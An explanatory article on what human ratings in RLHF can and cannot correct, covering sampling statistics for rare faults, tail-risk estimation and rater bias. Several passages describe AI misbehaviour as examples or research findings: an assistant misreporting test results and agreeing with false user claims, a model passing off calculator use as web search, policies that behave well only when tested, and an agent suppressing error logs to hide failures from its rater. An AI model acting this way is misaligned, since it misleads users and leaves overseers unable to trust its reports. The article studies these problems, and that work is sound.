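# What human ratings of sampled outputs can and cannot correct in a learned policy

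## How ratings of a few outputs are used to change a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Raters compare a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to produce more of what the second model scores highly. The method suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022. It is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check such as a unit test decides whether an answer is right. Language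 models now also provide many of the comparisons that only people used to provide.

Training on human ratings changes a policy, which is the learned rule a model uses to turn an input into an output, usually with some randomness. For a chat assistant, the input is the user's prompt and the conversation so far, and the same policy can give different answers to the same prompt. The outputs that people compared or scored form the rated sample. Any other input and output is an unrated case, and in a system with many users nearly every case is unrated. Training on the rated sample still changes behaviour on unrated cases, because one set of parameters produces all of the outputs. A few thousand judgements may therefore remove a systematic fault from millions of answers, or leave it in place without anyone noticing.

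### Origins

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. This can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could pay people to watch. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described a general version of this problem, semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The learner sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes (complete attempts at a task), but its performance counts on all of them. It could ignore the unlabelled episodes, but it would then learn very slowly. The researchers hoped for nearly the speed and robustness of full labelling, and suggested, among other approaches, training a model to predict the reward and using its estimates wherever the true reward was missing. As a simple first experiment, they proposed revealing the reward on a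 random 10% of episodes in a task like balancing a pole on a cart.

Learning from comparisons rather than numerical rewards has a separate, older origin. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two independent papers from 2011.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues combined earlier methods at a larger scale than anyone had before. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip they preferred, which took three to five seconds per pair. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices while the policy trained against its current estimate. The raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought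 the policy close to one trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policy learned substantially on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

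### From a comparison to a changed policy

For language models, the process starts from a policy that can already answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, whose training methods ChatGPT largely inherited. OpenAI made the starting policy by training GPT-3, which only continued text, to imitate answers that hired labellers had written to about 13,000 prompts.

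The next step is to draw inputs from the sampling frame, the set of situations from which outputs can be drawn for rating. The frame seldom matches the deployment distribution, which is how often each kind of input occurs when the model is in use. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers tried out earlier versions of the model, and added some that labellers wrote. They capped each user at 200 prompts, removed near-duplicates, and used nothing from customers who ran the model in their own products. These choices are reasonable, but each moves the sample away from actual use. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that the sample should ideally resemble deployment, with extra weight on examples that are difficult for the reward model. They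 add that the conversations developers collect in practice need not match any particular distribution well.

For each prompt, the policy then produces two or more outputs, and a rater makes a preference comparison by choosing the one they prefer. In an early application to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four outputs at once so that they would read each prompt only once. Developers mostly ask for comparisons rather than absolute scores because, as Christiano and colleagues found, people make comparisons more consistently. Some interfaces offer an eight-point scale from strong preference for one output to strong preference for the other, but according to Lambert, developers still reduce the answer to a binary choice.

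Comparisons are relative, so a rater given two bad answers will pick the less bad one. If both contain the same error, the choice carries no information about that error.

The comparisons then go into a reward model, which is a model fitted to the ratings that gives a score to any output, rated or not. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small added layer that puts out a single number. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Write r(x, y) for the score of output y on input x. The probability that a rater prefers y to another output y′ is

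P(y beats y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Chess uses the difference between two players' Elo ratings in much the same way to estimate the chance that one beats the other. To fit the reward model, the trainers adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ) over all comparisons.

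Suppose seven in ten raters prefer the first of two answers. The score difference that best fits their choices is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This number measures how often raters chose the first answer, and it reflects the answer's quality only as far as their choices do. The formula doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores, because adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions. Under the formula, the chance of a rater making a mistake also approaches zero as the score difference grows, but raters can make careless mistakes even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which accounts for careless mistakes but not for errors that raters share.

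In the last step, the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The policy generates outputs for new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. People take no part in this step. Ouyang and colleagues, who had 40 contractors, trained their reward model on labelled outputs for 33,000 prompts, then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model thus turns the sparse ratings of the 2016 problem into a dense training signal.

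Left to itself, this step would push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to score highest, including strange text on which its scores mean little. The objective therefore contains a penalty for leaving the starting policy. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, with π for the policy under training and π₀ for the starting policy, training maximises

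average of r(x, y) over outputs y drawn from π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy and an old one, it is the logarithm of an output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, averaged over the outputs the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the new policy always gives the same answer, the divergence is larger the rarer that answer was under the old policy. It is log 2, about 0.7, if the old policy gave the answer half the time, and log 1,000, about 6.9, if the old policy gave it once in a thousand draws.

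The constant β is the tilt strength, which is how hard training pushes the policy towards high reward and away from its starting point. Much of the literature, including Lambert's book, instead uses β for the reciprocal of this constant, placed directly in front of the KL term, so a larger β there means a weaker push. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The first reason concerns coverage, which is how well the rated sample represents the outputs that a given policy produces.

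The objective has an exact solution, if one ignores the limits of real networks and training runs:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Training multiplies the old probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Take the two answers from before, with a score difference of 0.85, and let the starting policy give each of them half the time. At β = 1 the trained policy gives the preferred answer 70% of the time, which exactly reproduces the split among the raters. At β = 5 it gives that answer almost 99% of the time, so a moderate majority among raters has become a near-certainty in the policy. An output whose starting probability is zero stays at zero whatever its score.

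Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges this solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward of an output equals 1/β times the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, plus a term that cancels in any comparison. Developers can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the starting policy keeps the KL constraint in force implicitly.

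Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, fitting a new reward model and training the policy again. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, though most of their comparisons came from policies trained only by imitation. On prompts from customers who had contributed no training data, their labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. The InstructGPT models still made up facts and sometimes failed to notice that a question rested on a false premise. An overall preference rate averages over every kind of prompt, so it can rise substantially while a particular fault remains just as common.

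### An assistant with four faults

In an invented example, an assistant answers 1,000,000 chat prompts a day. Its developer draws 3,000 of them (0.3%) at random, has the policy produce two outputs for each, and pays people to choose the better one. The assistant has four systematic faults, meaning that each recurs whenever a certain kind of situation comes up.

Fault 1 is that the assistant refuses harmless chemistry questions. For example, when somebody asks why bleach and ammonia must not be mixed, it declines to discuss dangerous substances. Such questions make up 2% of prompts, or 20,000 a day. Raters can easily see that the refusal is silly, and a second sample from the same prompt sometimes gives them a proper answer to prefer. This is the favourable case, and it illustrates the obstacle of generalisation. The policy has to apply what it learns from the few refusals that raters examined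 to all the other mistaken refusals, without also starting to answer questions it should refuse.

Fault 2 is that the assistant converts drug doses between units incorrectly. Confusing micrograms with milligrams makes a dose wrong by a factor of a thousand. The fault occurs on 1 prompt in 100,000, about ten times a day. A rater with a conversion table could catch the error. Any of these prompts could be sampled, but they are so rare that hardly any will be.

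Fault 3 represents a gap in the sampling frame, because it occurs outside the chat window. In some sessions the assistant uses tools to run programs and search files, and it misreports the results, for instance by writing that all tests passed when two failed. The developer draws prompts for rating only from the chat log, so these sessions are never selected, however common they are and however many chats the raters examine.

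Fault 4 is agreement with users' false statements, which Shapira and colleagues study as sycophancy. For example, a user mentions in passing that antibiotics cure colds, and the assistant bases its advice on that claim. This happens on 5% of prompts, or 50,000 a day, making it the most common fault in the chat log, and the raters examine plenty of examples. But they like these answers, because agreeing with the user seems friendly and competent, and many raters hold the same false belief or do not check it. The obstacle is rater-invisible error, a fault in an examined output that the rater does not notice or prefers to the correct answer. The underlying problem is that a policy can earn approval by misleading the people who judge it. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, which better practice can reduce but not remove.

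## What a random sample of rated outputs shows about the unrated ones

A random sample of outputs can mislead a developer even if raters judge every output in it correctly, because the sample may contain no examples of a particular fault. This is more likely when the fault is rare or the sample is small.

### The chance of drawing a fault

Let p be the share of prompts on which a fault occurs, and let a developer draw n prompts independently at random. A single draw misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

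1 − (1 − p)^n.

For small p, the chance of seeing at least one case in the sample is very nearly 1 − e^(−pn), so it depends almost entirely on pn, the expected number of cases in the sample. When pn is 1, the chance is only 63%, because some samples contain two or more cases and others contain none. When pn is 3, the chance is 95%.

The invented assistant with four faults answers 1,000,000 prompts a day, and raters examine a random 3,000 of the answers. Its mistaken refusals of chemistry questions (fault 1) affect 2% of prompts, so the sample should contain about 60. The chance that it contains none is less than one in 10^26. The sample also gives the developer a fair estimate of how common these refusals are, since 95% of such samples would give a rate between about 1.5% and 2.5%.

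The wrong dose conversions (fault 2) affect one prompt in 100,000, so a random sample of 3,000 has a 3% chance of including any. Otherwise, the raters see no wrong dose and the developer has nothing to correct. If raters examined 3,000 new prompts every day, they would find the first case after about a month on average. By then, the assistant would have given more than 300 wrong answers about doses.

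In this formula, p is the fault's rate within the sampling frame. The misreported test results (fault 3) occur outside the chat log, so p is zero for them.

A sample with no failures still limits how common a fault can be. If wrong doses occur at rate p, the probability that raters find none in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. This zero-failure bound is the 95% upper limit on the fault's rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of samples would contain no failures. For 3,000 prompts the limit is one in 1,000, which allows 1,000 failures a day at a million prompts a day. The true number is ten a day, but the sample is also consistent with 1,000 or none.

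| Prompts rated | Chance of seeing a wrong dose | Upper limit on the rate if none appears | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 3% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 26% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | nearly 100% | 0.0001% | 1 |

To show with this confidence that a fault occurs at most once a day, raters would have to examine as many prompts as the assistant receives in three days. Deliberately sampling suspicious cases can require far fewer ratings, but the simple formula then no longer applies.

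### Using the same ratings to choose a policy

The zero-failure bound holds for a policy that the developer fixed before drawing the sample. But in training, the developer uses the ratings to choose the policy. If the developer compares enough candidates using the same 3,000 ratings, a bad one may pass by luck.

Learning theory allows for this with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound. Let Π be a finite set of candidate policies, and suppose that the developer picks one that makes no errors on the sample. A candidate with an error rate above ε passes n ratings with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |Π| such candidates, so the chance that any of them passes is at most |Π| × e^(−εn). To keep this chance below δ, the developer needs

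n ≥ (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With a single candidate, ln|Π| is zero, so a δ of 5% again gives a limit of 3/n. With a million candidates, ln|Π| is 13.8, and the developer needs about 1,700 ratings to be 95% sure that the error rate is at most 1%. With 3,000 ratings, the limit falls to 0.56%, or 5,600 wrong answers a day. Choosing among a million policies takes less than six times as many ratings as testing one, because the number of ratings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

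The bound is useless for a large neural network if every setting of its parameters counts as a candidate. A billion parameters of 16 bits each have 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and an error rate of 1% would require about 1.1 trillion ratings. In practice, networks learn from far fewer ratings. The bound gives a number of ratings that is enough whichever passing candidate the developer picks, but training does not pick arbitrarily.

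The guarantee also depends on three assumptions. The developer must draw the rated prompts from the deployment distribution, which Ouyang and colleagues did only approximately. Each rating must show whether an output is right, which a preference comparison does not. The candidates must include a correct policy, because otherwise they might all fail. Without that last assumption, the developer has to estimate each candidate's error rate and choose the candidate with the lowest. Estimating all million error rates to within one percentage point takes about 88,000 ratings under the standard bound, rather than 1,700.

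The most important limitation is that ε is an average over all prompts. A policy with an error rate of 0.5% might make occasional mistakes on every subject or fail every time on one subject that makes up 0.5% of traffic. The assistant could get every dose conversion wrong and still have an error rate of 0.001%. To guarantee an average that low with a million candidates, the developer would need about 1.7 million ratings.

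### Kinds of prompt that the sample missed

A developer can also estimate the missing mass, which is the share of deployment inputs that belong to kinds of prompt absent from the sample, without knowing what those inputs contain. The developer first groups prompts into kinds, such as requests to convert a drug dose or to fix a spreadsheet formula. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size n.

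This works because any one of the 3,000 rated prompts can be treated as a new draw, with the other 2,999 as the sample. Its kind is missing from the other 2,999 exactly when that kind occurs once among the 3,000. If 240 kinds occur once, the chance that a randomly chosen rated prompt is of such a kind is 240/3,000, or 8%. The rated prompts were themselves drawn at random from the traffic, so about 8% of all traffic should belong to kinds that the sample missed. For the invented assistant, that is about 80,000 prompts a day. The developer can check the estimate by drawing another 1,000 prompts, about 80 of which should be of kinds not in the first sample.

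Each of the missing kinds of prompt may be very rare. If they were all as rare as dose conversions, it would take 8,000 of them to make up 8% of traffic. A developer could reasonably ignore any one of them, but would still have no direct evidence about the 8% of traffic they make up together.

Missing mass is the share of traffic made up of kinds of prompt that do not appear in the sample, where the policy has to rely on what it learned from other prompts. It is not an estimate of the failure rate, because the policy may handle most of those kinds correctly. It also depends on how the developer draws the categories. If all medical questions count as one kind, a single question about headaches covers dose conversions, whereas if every distinct wording is its own kind, nearly everything is missing. Ideally, each category would contain prompts on which the policy succeeds or fails together,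 but the developer does not know those categories in advance.

Users see the outputs that raters do not, so their reactions can help fill the gap. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) points out that some failures appear only in the full range of real use, and proposes having reasoning models examine users' responses for signs that something went wrong. This can find kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for, but a user who believes a wrong dose given by the model has no reason to object to it.

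### Counting faults in real traffic

Developers can examine much larger samples when models do the grading instead of people. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, tested how well such samples forecast a new model's behaviour. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as making up facts or lying about tool use. The researchers used the frequency of each kind in the sample as the forecast for the released model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

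OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. Most of these forecasts were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the latest model in the study, the researchers revised their method after the model's release but finalized the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

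The worst GPT-5.4 forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. If the true rate were 35 per 100,000, a random sample of 100,000 answers would almost never contain only two cases. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A larger sample from the same simulation would have given only a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

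They also compared their forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as in the previous release. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on the average score they had chosen beforehand. It was more useful where behaviour had changed, giving the closer forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Rates also varied within a single release, often by more than they changed between releases, though OpenAI altered its system prompts during that time. A developer who estimates p from one month's traffic cannot assume that it will be the same the next month.

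The researchers calculated how common an entirely new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to find it in about 700,000 sampled answers. They assumed that the audit would detect any pattern with at least ten cases in the sample, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one. The threshold is 0.00286%, or about 20 expected cases. The wrong dose conversions, at 0.001%, would fall below it. The sample would almost certainly include some of them, since about seven are expected, but the audit might not detect the pattern.

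OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Estimating probabilities too small to count

Most policies give different answers to the same prompt, so raters can miss a fault even on a prompt they examined. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, two sampled answers will both be harmless 99.8% of the time.

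Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models that had been through safety training on 313 harmful requests. When they generated one answer per request by always choosing the most probable next word or word fragment, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best in both tests, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic judge classified the answers, so some of the rare harmful ones may be misclassified.

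Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small probabilities to make forecasts. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled output to it shows a given behaviour. For prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This reduces to the earlier formula when all the probabilities are equal. A hundred prompts may produce no bad output, but some will have been more likely to produce one than others. The method uses the largest of these probabilities to predict the largest ones among many more prompts.

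Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

and estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation. For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The negative logarithm has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a reduction of one third. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, one prompt in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 at least 1.7%. A behaviour that never appeared in the evaluation would then probably appear if users repeated the worst prompt a few dozen times.

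This equation's form comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many random draws approaches one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. This reasoning is a reason to try the formula, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

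In the main experiments, a language model wrote up to 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and versions of both that had received only initial training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the elicitation probabilities had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the researchers' method.

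The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 requests. Their forecasts from 1,000 evaluation requests were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20. In another experiment, they asked a Claude model multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions developers use to set up an assistant. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing a misaligned action, such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down, were off by only 0.05 on average. Real use of these systems is more varied than either set of machine-written prompts.

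Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most about 1,000 times as large as the evaluation, with prompts from the same source. They did not test what happens when the kind of prompt changes. The assistant with the wrong dose conversions, for example, may get nearly every dose question wrong but make no similar errors on other prompts. Until a dose question enters the sample, the ten highest values come from other subjects, so extrapolating from them would miss the fault. Extrapolation is more plausible when every prompt is an attempt at the same thing, as in the misuse experiments.

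Another approach, importance sampling, makes a rare event more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate. The developer draws from an altered distribution and weights each case by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose that a policy gets every dose question wrong, and that dose questions are 10,000 times as common in an altered set of prompts and make up one tenth of it. A thousand draws then contain about 100 wrong doses. Each has a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is 100 × 1/10,000 divided by 1,000, or one in 100,000, which is the true rate. To use this method, the developer has to know which prompts to make more common.

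*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an early comparison of methods for estimating the probability that a random input leads a model to produce a particular rare token (a word or word fragment) next. It used three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton ran each model more than four billion times per input distribution to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, too few to estimate these probabilities by counting how often the token appeared.

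Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that searched for inputs likely to produce the target token. The other two estimated the probability from the model's internal values without finding such an input. One of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the values just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones. The other, Gaussian Logit Difference, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The two importance-sampling methods were the most accurate, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Gaussian Logit Difference was the least accurate and barely better than guessing the same probability every time. Every input consisted of independently drawn tokens, and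 every output was a single token, so the experiment was very different from conversations with an assistant.

Later work has studied whole answers. Angell and colleagues altered models to give harmful answers more often, then reweighted the results to estimate how likely such answers were from the original models. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They also found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt may not hold for another with the same meaning.

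Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event from a series of more common ones. Their method finds the prompts with the most extreme responses so far, explores similar prompts, and repeats this with a higher threshold. If one prompt in ten passes at each of four successive thresholds, the probability of passing all four is one in 10,000. They applied the method to very long and repetitive answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They generated the prompts from a mathematical distribution over tokens. They note that the results can be used to compare models but do not estimate how often users will encounter the behaviour.

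### The objection to relying on samples

Importance sampling has to find at least some inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give a cryptographic hash function as an example where this isn't feasible. The function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but we can easily estimate the string's probability by treating the output as random. A policy might likewise have failures that no search can find, but whose probability someone could work out from how the policy computes its outputs.

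*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one ARC researcher's own view, describes the guiding rule of ARC's work as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. On this view, a low error rate on 100 random inputs is no reason to believe that the average error rate is low. The concern is that training may have shaped the policy to look good to people, and possibly to deceive them, so it might behave well whenever there are signs of a test and badly otherwise. A developer who relies on sampling would also have to wait for a catastrophic failure to occur in the sample, while ARC wants to estimate the probability of such a failure before anyone has seen one.

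The post illustrates the difference with a problem from number theory. Score every whole number up to 2^30 (about a billion) as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 530 scores of +1 and 470 of −1. Sampling gives an average of 60/1,000, or 0.06. An estimate of the kind ARC wants starts from a reason to expect equal numbers of each and treats the scores as unrelated to one another. The 1,000 checked scores then don't change the expected average of zero for the unchecked numbers, so the estimate is 60/2^30, which is almost zero and much closer to the true average than 0.06. If the starting assumptions were wrong, the estimate could be very bad, and someone would have to find the missing structure and add it.

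ARC conjectures that for every type of network, some estimate based on the network's internal structure performs at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random parameters. Its researchers have achieved this for a simple type of network with random inputs. A trained language model is harder because training has given it structure that random parameters lack. ARC acknowledges that it does not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning such structure into a better estimate, and that it has no clear definition of the kind of explanation it is looking for.

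Random sampling has a better justification than ARC's rule suggests. The zero-failure bound relies on the random draw, not on unseen outputs resembling seen ones, and it holds however the policy works inside. Even someone who designed the policy to cause harm could not keep its failures out of a sample that the developer had not yet drawn. However, the policy must behave the same way in the sample as in use. Replayed conversations come close to meeting this condition. When Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, it classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the material in conventional test suites.

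ARC's objection is therefore strongest for failures so serious that even one is unacceptable. A developer needs 30 million sampled outputs with no failures to put a 95% upper limit of one in ten million on the failure rate. For a policy that makes billions of decisions, that limit still allows hundreds of failures.

ARC accepts sampling as a way to learn about the inputs because users' requests, unlike the policy, have not gone through training that might make them misleading. Nobody can deduce from first principles how often people ask for help with homework, so even a perfect analysis of the policy would depend on a description of its inputs built from a sample. If that sample lacked some kind of prompt, the analysis could account for it only through assumptions about what else people might ask.

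## Errors that raters miss in the outputs they examine

Sampling a faulty output helps only if the rater recognises the fault. Raters make many mistakes, and the effect on training depends on whether those mistakes point in the same direction. Independent mistakes mostly cancel out over many ratings, but a mistake that most raters share remains. Collecting more ratings then only makes the developer more certain of the wrong result.

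### Random noise and shared bias

Suppose that each rater picks the better of two answers 70% of the time and that the raters' mistakes are independent. If three raters vote on a pair, the majority is right 78% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two of them make a mistake. With 25 raters, the majority is right 98% of the time.

Voting makes ratings less accurate for fault 4, the invented assistant's habit of agreeing with users' false statements. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of preferring an answer that agrees with the false statement to one that corrects it. A single rater chooses the correct answer 40% of the time, but a majority vote of 25 raters does so only 15% of the time.

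| Raters voting on each pair | Majority is right, if each rater is right 70% of the time | Majority is right, if each rater prefers agreement 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 2% |

Developers often buy only one rating per pair and pool the ratings across prompts by training a reward model on them, but pooling doesn't remove the bias either. A random sample of 3,000 prompts should include about 150 on which the assistant agrees with a false statement. If the other answer in each of those pairs corrects the user, raters will prefer agreement in about 90 of them. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this 60% preference into a score advantage for agreement of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Collecting 100 times as many ratings would reduce the 95% margin of error on the measured preference from about 8 percentage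 points to 0.8, but the score advantage would stay about the same. Optimising the policy against these scores can then make the bias stronger than it was among the raters.

Random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. If 70% of the labels favour the better answer and 30% of all labels then flip at random, 58% still favour it (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public set of comparisons after flipping some of the labels. Flipping 10% at random lowered the models' accuracy at predicting preferences by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved in a small model when about 16% of labels were wrong, and in a larger one when about 33% were.

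Which labels were wrong also mattered. The reward models kept most of what they had learned when Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps, but lost nearly all of it when the flipped pairs were the 30% with the smallest gaps. Two datasets with the same error rate can therefore produce very different reward models, and a developer cannot tell which one they have from the error rate alone.

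Measuring a reward model's accuracy on new comparisons may not reveal a bias that raters share. If the people who label the test pairs also prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model that has learned this preference scores higher on the test. Checking whether raters agree with one another has the same weakness, since raters who share a false belief will give matching ratings based on it.

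Shared working conditions, like shared beliefs, could produce such a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long periods of stressful annotation may change which answers raters reward, for instance in conversations about distress. They propose a way to test this but have no data yet on whether the shift occurs. If the shift is persistent, averaging doesn't remove it, even when the raters work independently. Correlated errors also reduce the information in each additional rating. A hundred ratings whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another estimate an average only about as precisely as nine independent ratings.

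Asking raters to explain their choices may be a poor safeguard because the explanations may be unreliable. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice on a separate page. On four trials per person, the page secretly displayed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The experiment shows that people can write a plausible reason for a preference they never expressed, so a plausible reason is weak evidence that a rating is sound. It does not show that the original choices were wrong, because the swaps came after them.

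### Work that the rater cannot see

Careful raters also make systematic errors when they cannot see everything the policy did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the rater forms a belief about what probably happened from the available observations, then prefers whichever outcome has the higher expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then selects the policy whose work looks best to the rater on average.

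In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics cards. The rater reads only a log. Installing the drivers alone is worth 1 point, installing both is worth 11, and a failed CUDA installation leaves a total of −4. The agent can also suppress error messages during the installation, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure doesn't. A hidden failure is worth −5 because people dislike hidden failures.

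A log that mentions only the drivers is therefore ambiguous, because the agent may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. Suppose the rater considers the two equally likely and values the silence at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both installations succeeded | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed with normal logging | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
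| CUDA failed with errors suppressed | One success | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stopped after the drivers | One success | 1 | −2 |

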